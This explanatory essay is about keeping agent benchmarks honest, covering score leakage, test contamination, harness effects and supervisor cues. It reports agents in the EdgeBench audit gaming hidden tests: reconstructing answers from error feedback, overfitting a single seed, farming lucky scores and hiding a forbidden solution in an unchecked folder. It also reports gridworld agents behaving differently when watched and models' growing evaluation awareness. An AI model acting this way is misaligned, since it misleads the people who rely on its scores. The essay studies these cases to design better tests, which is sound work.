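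All nine of the top teams still used hand-made knowledge to shorten the list of possible actions, for example by removing actions that human experts almost never used. Milani and colleagues concluded that teams had put a lot of effort into this, and planned to hide the meaning of the actions the next time.

Guss, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*, explain how the disguise worked. The organisers trained a pair of networks, an encoder $g$ and a decoder $f$, to translate between Minecraft's real actions $X$ and lists of 64 numbers between −1 and 1, which together form a box $Z$. They did the same for the inventory. The training minimised

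$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[d(f(g(x)), x) + \text{hinge}(g(x), Z)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\text{hinge}(f(z), X)\big].$$

The first term measures how much an action $x$ changes when it is encoded and then decoded, so making it small ensures that the agent can still take every action. The hinge terms are penalties that are zero inside the permitted range and grow outside it. They keep the codes inside the box and ensure that any point in the box decodes to a valid action. A team could no longer write a rule such as "if you have wood, make planks", because it didn't know which numbers stood for wood or for making planks.

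Instead, many teams sorted the disguised actions of human players into groups, typically over a hundred, and let the agent choose among the groups. This method would work for any game with recordings of people playing, so the disguise had led teams to more general methods. But teams could still use some knowledge of Minecraft. Three of the seven teams that scored in the second round used the rewards to divide the task into stages. The milestones come in a roughly fixed order and mostly have different reward values, so an agent's running total gives a good idea of what it has already made. Guss and colleagues acknowledge that teams still designed their methods around the game's general structure, and that the images weren't disguised.

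The disguise seems to have made the contest harder for most teams. The average of the top nine scores fell from 31.8 in 2019 to 8.1 in 2020 in the first round, and from 25.8 to 16.4 in the second. The second-round average for 2020 includes two zeros because only seven teams scored at all. But the best team of 2020 scored 72.5, more than the winner of 2019. The two years had different teams and different limits on training time, so the comparison is only suggestive. No team found a diamond in either year.

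Retraining an agent with new textures blocks knowledge that the developers put into the code, such as a hand-written detector for brown tree trunks. It doesn't test whether the agent has learned a visual shortcut, because the agent trains and takes the test with the same new textures and can learn a new shortcut that works just as well.

### How much a score gives away

Hidden tests can still leak information through the scores. Suppose a battery has 300 hidden tests, and developers receive only the number of tests their agent passed, as they did in the Animal-AI competition. The count can take 301 values, from 0 to 300, so it reveals at most

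$$\log_2 301 \approx 8.2 \text{ bits}.$$

If developers learn the result of every test separately, they can receive up to 300 bits, one per test. The actual figures are lower for a typical agent because some results are much more likely than others. If developers already expect an agent to pass about 30% of the tests, within the usual sampling error, learning how many it passed gives them only about 5 bits.

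These small amounts of information add up, because developers can design submissions to answer specific questions. For example, a developer could submit an agent that rolls forwards if the first frame contains a pink ramp and otherwise stays still. Its pass count would show how many of the hidden tests with a visible ramp can be passed just by rolling forwards. Another submission could do the same for blue platforms. At 8.2 bits each, 37 counts could in theory carry as much information as a full list of 300 results. Limiting the number of submissions therefore matters even when each one receives only a single number.

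A developer can also gain from feedback without learning anything about the tests, simply by submitting many agents. Suppose 100 equally good agents each have a true pass rate of 30%, and the 300 tests are independent. The standard error of each score is about 2.6 points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is

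$$0.30 + 2.51\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{300}} \approx 0.366.$$

The winner appears to pass 36.6% of tests, about 20 more tests than its ability warrants, and would probably pass around 30% of a new set. The inflation grows slowly with the number of submissions, with an expected best score of about 34.1% for 10 agents and 38.6% for 1,000.

In real batteries, luck can inflate the best score by more or less than this. If the 300 tests were 100 tasks with three near-identical variants each, the expected best score among 100 agents would rise to about 41.5%, because there would be fewer independent results to average out the luck. But agents from the same developer often pass and fail the same tests, so their scores vary together and the best is less far above the rest. In either case, the remedy is to test the finalists again on levels not used to select them, as OpenAI did in the Retro Contest.

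Organisers can introduce the same bias. AIcrowd, which hosted the Procgen contest, announced that the final ranking would average three training runs of each submission, but according to Mohanty and colleagues, the final score was the highest of the three. The best of three runs lies on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so this rule favours methods whose results vary more between runs. If two methods both average 0.50, but one has a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs and the other 0.04, their expected final scores are about 0.51 and 0.53. That difference is larger than the 0.01 that separated second and third place in the generalisation track.

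### Agents that worked out the hidden answers

Language-model agents can now do the developer's part too, by writing a program, submitting it, reading the score and trying again for hours. This makes leaks through feedback much more practical to exploit, because an agent can keep submitting after a person would have lost interest.

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance benchmark with 134 tasks of this kind, in areas such as scientific modelling, software engineering and games. Agents work on each task for at least 12 hours. The hidden tests and grading scripts sit in a separate software environment that the agent can't open. The agent sends its work to a server, which runs the tests and returns whatever feedback the task allows.

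While building the benchmark, the researchers audited the agents' records for ways of raising the score without the intended skill. They revised or excluded the affected tasks, and they describe the cases as development diagnostics rather than official results. The cases therefore show what can go wrong with this kind of feedback, but not how often it happens in the finished benchmark.

One task was to predict the flow of a fluid behind a cylinder, and the feedback included the absolute error on each hidden case, which almost reveals the answer. If a guess of 5 has an error of 3, the true value is either 2 or 8, and a second guess of 8 shows which. The real task was harder, presumably because each error combined many predicted values, but one agent treated the errors as equations and solved them over more than 400 submissions. It then submitted a table of the answers and got a perfect score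 of 1.000, while the best submission that used a physical model scored 0.165.

Another agent had to control a simulated two-legged walker. The hidden test at that point was a single episode with a fixed random seed, so the agent could fit its controller to that episode. The controller scored 301.5 on the test's seed but averaged about 12 over 100 other episodes. The agent had memorised a level, which is the crudest shortcut, using only the scores it received.

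Reporting only the best of many attempts can exaggerate how well a program performs. In a run on the dungeon game *NetHack*, an agent removed a fixed random seed from its program after noticing that more variable results would give it a better chance of a lucky score. Its best score in 311 submissions was 1,501, about three times its average of 484.

There were weak points besides feedback. In a programming task, the checks for cheating skipped one folder, and an agent put a forbidden solution there. The solution passed 82 of the 84 hidden cases and scored 0.980, while the best legitimate attempt scored 0.121. In a task about stock prices, an agent tried to look up the target data online but had no network access.

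Zhu and colleagues responded with several safeguards:

- They gave less detailed feedback, or combined it across cases, where it could reveal hidden answers.
- They limited the number of submissions and made agents wait between them.
- They tested programs with random behaviour on several hidden seeds.
- They extended the checks for cheating to every folder an agent could write to.
- They cut off network access for tasks whose answers might be online.

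The designers don't claim that these measures stop every attack. The benchmark is supposed to measure how well agents learn from feedback, so they can't just withhold it. The paper's learning curves show the best score an agent has reached so far, which can never fall, so part of the rise on tasks with noisy scores may be luck. The server takes snapshots of the agent's work at regular intervals and grades them without showing the agent the result. Averaging these hidden scores would be a useful check on the best-so-far figures.

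A submitted program can also leak tests to the people who wrote it. The MineRL organisers therefore ran submissions without network access, and in 2020 they withheld logs from sensitive stages of the evaluation. Keeping tests secret also requires isolating the agent from the grading scripts, because an agent that can open them doesn't need to deduce anything from its scores.

### Why reusing a test set often does little harm

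Researchers have used some machine learning test sets for years, with far more than 400 submissions, and the scores have stayed surprisingly informative. A standard mathematical result shows how bad things could get in theory. Suppose a developer's choices depend on the hidden tests only through the feedback, and the feedback over the whole contest can take $M$ different forms. The developer can then end up with at most $M$ different agents. With $n$ independent tests, there is at least a 95% chance that every one of those agents has a test score within

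$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/0.05)}{2n}}$$

of its true pass rate.

If a developer makes 20 submissions to a battery of 300 tests and sees the full pass count each time, $M = 301^{20}$ and the limit is 44 percentage points, which is practically no guarantee. If the developer learns only whether each submission beat the previous best, $M$ is at most $2^{20}$ and the limit falls to 17 points. These limits are for the worst case, and a contest's results could be much more accurate than they guarantee.

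The evidence suggests that most gains on reused test sets are real. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reviews several earlier studies. Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two widely used image collections. Models were less accurate on the new sets, but those that did better on the old sets mostly did better on the new ones too. Roelofs and colleagues compared the public and final rankings of over a hundred Kaggle contests and found little sign of substantial overfitting. One proposed explanation is that competing models tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how far one can lead by luck.

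The evidence on tuning is less reassuring. According to the same review, a large reanalysis by Schneider and colleagues found that overfitting an algorithm's settings to a validation set was common but usually mild. In some cases, though, the chosen settings did worse on new data than the defaults.

Bertran and colleagues tested another explanation, that successful methods are easy to describe. If a researcher can pass on what they learned from a test set in a few words, those words can't contain much about the quirks of its individual examples. The idea can be tested with language-model agents because, unlike researchers, they can start again with no memory of what they have seen.

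In the main experiment, an agent called the explorer trained models on one set of data and received their scores on a separate validation set. It could try up to several hundred versions. Whenever it reached a new best score, another agent summarised its method in at most 32 or 64 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or less). A third agent, the reproducer, tried to match the score using only this summary and the training data. All three agents were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The researchers repeated this on eight tasks, including image recognition, language modelling and predictions from census data.

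With 32 tokens, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's score, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. The summaries did carry information, since a reproducer with no summary did no better than the explorer's first attempt. In one language-modelling run, 16 tokens were enough, but performance dropped sharply at 8, which left no room for details such as the batch size.

The researchers then gave the explorer one bit of feedback after each attempt, indicating whether it had beaten the previous best. On all eight tasks, the resulting models performed as well as or slightly better than those from explorers given full scores, when tested on data no agent had seen. This suggests that benchmark builders can give much less feedback without slowing honest development. On five classification tasks, the theory guaranteed that scores would be within 0.6 to 2.5 points of the truth, and scores on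 validation and fresh data differed by at most 1.9 points.

To check that the method could detect overfitting, Bertran and colleagues deliberately caused it by giving explorers direct access to the validation examples and telling them to maximise the validation score by any means. For several tasks they also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on fresh data. Reproducers with 128-token summaries failed to match the explorer at every one of those 38 checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64. Evidently, they couldn't reproduce the inflated part of the score from the summary.

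This is limited evidence for reinforcement learning, because none of the eight tasks involved an agent acting in an environment and the validation sets had at least 5,000 examples. With one-bit feedback, up to 50 attempts and seven improvements, the general formula gives a limit of 4.7 points for 5,000 examples and about 19 points for 300 arenas. A language model may also have seen parts of these well-known data sets before the experiment, which would bypass both the summary and the one-bit feedback.

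The two sets of findings are compatible. The ordinary explorers received one overall score from thousands of examples, and the easiest way to raise it was to try a better method. In the EdgeBench cases, the feedback described individual answers, or the whole test was a single episode, or one attempt could score far above the rest by luck. A builder with a small test battery should therefore assume that reuse is more harmful than it has been for ImageNet, and report only coarse totals.

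### Hidden tests that contain the same cue

The formula's guarantee covers the difference between an agent's score on the hidden tests and its average score on *tests of the same kind*. If a cue is reliable in all tests of that kind, a high score earned by relying on it is accurate by this standard.

Short summaries don't help with this either, because shortcuts are often easy to describe. "Run right and jump over things" fits in 32 tokens. A reproducer given this summary could train an agent that did well on CoinRun without looking for the coin, and the agent would do just as well on secret levels with the coin in the usual place.

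Similarly, in the arena with the green and yellow balls, an agent that follows the floor colour can pass every hidden level if the builder uses the same generator for the hidden and public levels.

The *Sonic* benchmark had this problem to some extent. Nichol and colleagues took their test levels from zones that also had levels in the training set. Levels in the same zone tend to share objects and textures, so the test consisted mostly of familiar scenery in new layouts. That is a sensible way to test whether an agent can handle new layouts. But if an agent had learned to jump whenever a certain texture appeared, and this worked throughout a zone, the shortcut would have raised its test score even if the 11 test levels had been kept secret.

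Before using a hidden set, a builder can check whether it shares cues with the public levels, for example by training a cue-only agent, as in the category check, on the public levels and running it on the hidden ones. If it clearly beats an agent with no input on the hidden levels, the cue works in both sets. The builder or a trusted outsider has to run this check, because secrecy also prevents everyone else from inspecting the tests for cues. They can publish the cue-only agent's score without revealing any levels.

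Changing the cue between training and testing also helps, even when the organisers run both. The MineRL organisers had the original Minecraft textures and two other sets. Training each agent with one set and testing it with another would have shown how much the agent itself depended on the game's appearance.

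## Testing agents that may have met the benchmark before

The MineRL organisers retrained every agent from random weights, so they knew exactly what it had seen before its test. Nobody outside the developer can know this about an agent built on a language model, because the model has already learned from an enormous collection of text that outsiders can't search. Splitting the levels is enough to hold out a test from an agent trained from scratch, but for a language model the test must also be absent from that text, and the developer may struggle to remove every copy.

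A model may have read a test together with its answer, the test alone, or only articles about the benchmark. Even the articles could help. If someone reports online that the arena with two balls has blue floors on its "green" levels, a language model that has read this could follow the floor colour in its first episode, without having played any training levels. A model could also recognise the benchmark from its format and infer what kind of answer usually works.

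### A colour code that nobody supplied

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks run by the ARC Prize Foundation. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule. Language models receive the grids as rows of digits, where each digit stands for one of ten colours.

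ARC Prize (2025) reported that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while working on one of these puzzles, wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid". The prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but ARC's code uses 3 for green and 6 for magenta. Someone who knew the ten colours but not their numbers would have a 1 in 90 chance of guessing both correctly. The excerpt is hand-picked, but a model that had not been trained on ARC data would be unlikely to mention colours at all.

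This is strong evidence that the model had learned from material about ARC, but not that it had memorised any answers. The foundation publishes 400 training puzzles so that test-takers can learn the format, and people who discuss them name the colours. A model could learn the code from those discussions without seeing any of the puzzles used for official scores. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes two unpublished sets of 120 puzzles each for the second version of ARC. One is fully private. The other is "semi-private", meaning that the foundation has sent its puzzles to commercial models through the companies' servers, which carries some risk of a leak.

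Chollet and colleagues are more concerned about similarity. If the public and private puzzles are too alike, a model that has practiced a lot on the public ones can do well on the private ones without having seen them. They believe this is happening, but can't tell whether developers intended it or how much it helps. Such a model may be skilled at ARC puzzles, but its high score is weaker evidence that it can handle problems it couldn't prepare for, which is what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

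A tester could measure how much the usual colour numbering helps a model by randomly renumbering the colours in each puzzle. The rule would stay the same in most puzzles, so a lower score would suggest that the model had benefited from recognising the usual numbering, but it wouldn't show that the model knew any answers.

### Finishing half a question

A more direct test for memorised material comes from research on mathematics. Developers often train language models on maths problems by giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In 2025, researchers found that some of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500, a popular set of 500 problems, even when they were trained with random rewards. Meta's Llama models gained little or nothing. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the improvement had to come from something the Qwen models had already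 learned.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen2.5 had seen the benchmark problems before. They gave models the first 60% of each problem, let them continue, and checked whether the models reproduced the rest word for word and whether they gave the right answer.

| Test | Model | Rest of problem reproduced | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% |
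| MATH-500 | Llama3.1-8B | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | Llama3.1-8B | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Qwen2.5 could answer MATH-500 questions after being shown only the first part, which a model can't normally do. This is very good evidence that it had already seen many of the problems. Results on AIME, a mathematics competition, fit this explanation. Qwen2.5-Math completed six of the 30 problems from 2024 and none of the 30 from 2025.

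Testing whether a model can complete a partly shown problem requires a baseline, because some endings are easy to guess. With 80% of each problem visible, Llama reproduced the rest of 17.8% of the MATH-500 problems, and Qwen2.5-Math did so for five of the 100 problems in LiveMathBench. A low rate doesn't rule out exposure, since a model's training data may have included a translated or reworded version of a problem.

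### Does contamination explain the gains?

To see whether random rewards would help on unfamiliar problems, Wu, Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems with 1 to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step ones, and kept 300 of each for validation. Many answers were long decimals that the model would almost never get exactly right, so the correct reward gave partial credit for coming close:

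$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right).$$

Here $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the right answer, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. With this reward, the model improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. The researchers concluded that the gains on MATH-500 came mainly from contamination.

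However, besides being new, the problems tested long calculations instead of the varied mathematics in MATH-500, and the reward worked differently. Random rewards might have failed because the model was already worse at this kind of problem.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested that alternative. They measured how good a model already was at a task by the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct. They looked for tasks where a model was strong but showed no sign of contamination, and found two in KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning problems that require little outside knowledge. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before training and after training with each type of reward.

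| Model and test | Before | Correct reward | Random reward | Wrong answers rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KOR "operation" | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KOR "operation" | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KOR "counterfactual" | 17.2 | 79.6 | 30.8 | 12.8 |
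| Llama-3.1-8B, KOR "counterfactual" | 86.4 | 88.8 | 87.2 | 83.2 |

Neither model could complete any of the "operation" problems from a partial prompt, yet both improved on them with random rewards, so contamination doesn't seem necessary for the effect. But the "counterfactual" results don't fit the alternative explanation neatly, because both models got worse when the researchers rewarded wrong answers. Part of the improvement may come from learning to present an answer. Rewarding correct formatting alone raised Qwen's "operation" score by 10 points, compared with 26.4 for the random reward.

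Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also found gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Alibaba model, but they dispute part of the proposed mechanism. The training algorithm limits how far one update can change the probability of each token. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.5 can rise only to 0.6, but a token at 0.85 could rise to 1.02. Since probabilities can't exceed 1, the limit doesn't restrict the second token's rise. Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue that this favours outputs that are already likely, including memorised answers. Chen and colleagues calculated the size of this bias and concluded that it can't directly improve performance. In their account, the limit makes the model's output more predictable, which doesn't always help.

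The models' internal signals also provide evidence of memorisation. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) copied these signals from a Qwen model trained with spurious rewards into the original model, one layer at a time. They traced the retrieval of memorised answers to layers 18 to 20, and could strengthen or weaken that retrieval by scaling the signals of particular units. Llama did not show this pattern. In the partial-prompt test, the newer Qwen3-8B showed the same signs of contamination as Qwen2.5.

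Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before this training and right afterwards, but a model that had only learned to present its answers properly would show the same change. They also used MinervaMath as a main example of contamination, although Qwen2.5-Math had completed just one of the benchmark's 272 problems in the earlier partial-prompt test.

It is well established that Qwen2.5 had seen much of MATH-500, but it is not established that this explains all its gains from random rewards. A random-reward run is still a useful control for judging a trained agent. Training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's MATH-500 score by 16.7 points, more than half of the 30.2 points gained with the correct reward. A reader who saw only the 30.2-point gain would probably overestimate how much mathematics the model learned from the correct reward.

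Comparing the same model across conditions also helps. The agent that learned to make needless web searches was also a Qwen2.5 model, but the test used the same problems with and without the cue, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the difference.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with interactive games. As *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains, the agent sees coloured grids of 64 by 64 cells and a list of available actions, which can include moving, clicking on a cell and undoing a move. It has to discover what the objects are, what its actions do and how to complete a level. The benchmark has 25 public games with 183 levels, 55 semi-private games for the organisers' own evaluations, and 55 private games for competitions, according to *Schema* (2026).

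The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people playing for the first time. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) squares this ratio, and *VISTA* (2026) gives the upper limit as 115%. If $h$ is the human baseline for a level and $a$ is the agent's number of actions, the score for a completed level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ (h/a)^2\right).$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. If the weights in a six-level game run from 1 to 6, an agent that completes the first three levels at the human baseline and then gets stuck scores $6/21$, or about 29%.

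This design makes recognising the benchmark less useful, because each game has its own rules, but recognition can still help. An agent that knows the format could expect later levels to build on earlier ones, and could test each action once before doing anything else. Material about the games is also accumulating. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports over a million plays and draws on downloadable records of the models' reasoning in the public games. Later models may well learn from such records.

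### One model, two scores

Both models in that analysis scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored much higher. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation reported 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness on the same day.

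A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It controls what the model receives at each turn, what information carries over between turns, which tools the model can use and whether it chooses one action at a time or several. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models, while the Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the material available to the model at each step.

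The winner of an ARC Prize milestone award shows how much a harness can do. Its harness lets a small language model write and run Python code while it plays. The model can view the board as a picture or as text and zoom in on regions, and the harness discards the oldest messages so the game can continue indefinitely. Only actions in the game count towards the score, so an agent can do any amount of calculation between moves without lowering its score.

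Harnesses also affected scores on the earlier puzzles. Chollet and colleagues verified one that raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on the second version of ARC-AGI from 31% to 54% and its cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. They list such results in a separate category on their leaderboard.

Astra's two scores differ in what counts as the agent, so keeping the test games secret can't settle which score to use. Secrecy limits what the agent could have learned about the games in advance. The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with other models under the same conditions. The 99.9% score is more relevant to what Astra can do with OpenAI's software around it. Neither measures the model alone, since even a standard harness determines what is kept in memory.

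A harness can also supply part of the skill a benchmark is meant to test. For example, an instruction to try every button at the start would help in many hidden games, but the agent would no longer have to think of exploring. Help with managing context is less suspect because it is useful in almost any long task. But it also supplies part of the tested skill if the benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can keep track of what it has learned.

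Changing how a game looks could have a similar effect. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes rough text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games. People didn't have the same efficiency advantage on these as on the originals, so the originals' difficulty may depend partly on perception. Converting the games to text also changed their logic somewhat, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Newer results are hard to compare with Astra's. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists an official score of 16.53 on hidden competition games, where systems run offline on a single graphics processor for up to nine hours. It also lists results for frontier models on the public games, with no such limits and no independent check. The difference between the two sets of results doesn't measure contamination, because the games, models, computing power and scoring methods all differ. To isolate the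 effect of exposure, a tester would have to run the same model in the same harness on public and hidden games of similar difficulty.

### Language models in the Animal-AI arena

The Animal-AI tests had been public for about four years when Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) used them to test language models in *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro three attempts at each of 40 tasks, four from each of the competition's ten categories. The models moved by writing short commands, such as "Turn(90)", and received a new picture after each set of commands.

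All three models passed some of the simplest tests but very few in the harder categories. They never did better than the ten best entrants from 2019, and the 59 children from the earlier comparison did better than the models in every category. Adding a worked example to the prompt made no consistent difference in the three easiest categories. These models are now several generations old, so the results are not a good guide to what current ones can do.

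The controls made the tests harder for the models than for children. A model that turned all the way around received no picture until it had finished turning, so it could miss food at its side. It could also write at most 30 sets of commands per episode, and it often narrowly missed the food because its movements were too coarse. The low scores may therefore reflect problems with steering as much as poor understanding of objects.

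Mecattaf and colleagues argue that using the models without further training ensures that they haven't trained specifically on these tests. But the developers could have included the published levels, or articles about them, in the original training data. Contamination is a much bigger concern for high scores than for low ones, and if the models had read about the tests, it evidently didn't help them much.

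The prompt also explained the objects, including red "lava" and pushable grey blocks, so the models didn't need to remember Animal-AI's colour code. The 2019 entrants had to learn it or have it built in. If a newer model does well, a tester could change the colours in both the arena and the prompt, or show the model the first frame of a published level and ask where the hidden food is. If the model answers correctly more often than on newly built levels of the same kind, it has probably seen the published ones.

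### A visible sign of supervision

An agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a small grid in which the agent loses one point per step and has to reach a goal worth 50 points. A short route crosses a yellow tile, and a longer one avoids it. In half of the episodes, chosen at random, a supervisor is present and the agent loses 30 points for stepping on the tile. In the other half there is no penalty. The agent can always see whether the supervisor is there.

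The designers want the agent to take the long route every time, so they also give it a second score, hidden from it, that subtracts the 30 points whether or not the supervisor is present. They trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps. Both learned to earn a high reward by taking the short route when the supervisor was absent, so they did badly on the hidden score.

Suppose the short route saves $d$ steps. Compared with the long route, it changes the agent's reward by

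$$d - 30 \ \text{ with the supervisor}, \qquad d \ \text{ without}.$$

The agents were therefore right to use the sign of supervision if the aim was to maximise their reward. In the arena with two balls, by contrast, an agent that follows the floor colour loses reward as soon as the pairing changes. The supervisor is an irrelevant cue only when agents are judged by the hidden score, because the best route under that score never changes.

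If the agent couldn't see the supervisor, the short route would change its average reward by $d - 15$, so it would do best to always take the long route if the short one saved fewer than 15 steps. Leike and colleagues suggest a similar remedy, having a supervisor inspect at random so that the agent always has a reason to behave as if someone were watching. They also suggest penalising an agent when its actions carry information about whether the supervisor is present.

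Hidden levels would miss this behaviour if the supervisor were present in all of them. Leike and colleagues compare the agent to the diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test. To catch the behaviour, the tester has to run the same levels with and without the sign of supervision and compare how often the agent crosses the tile.

With language models, the sign is harder to guess. Apollo Research and OpenAI (September 2025) reported that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Possible signs include a familiar puzzle format, an unusually tidy task or a scoring rule in the prompt. A tester who suspects one of these can run the same kind of comparison.
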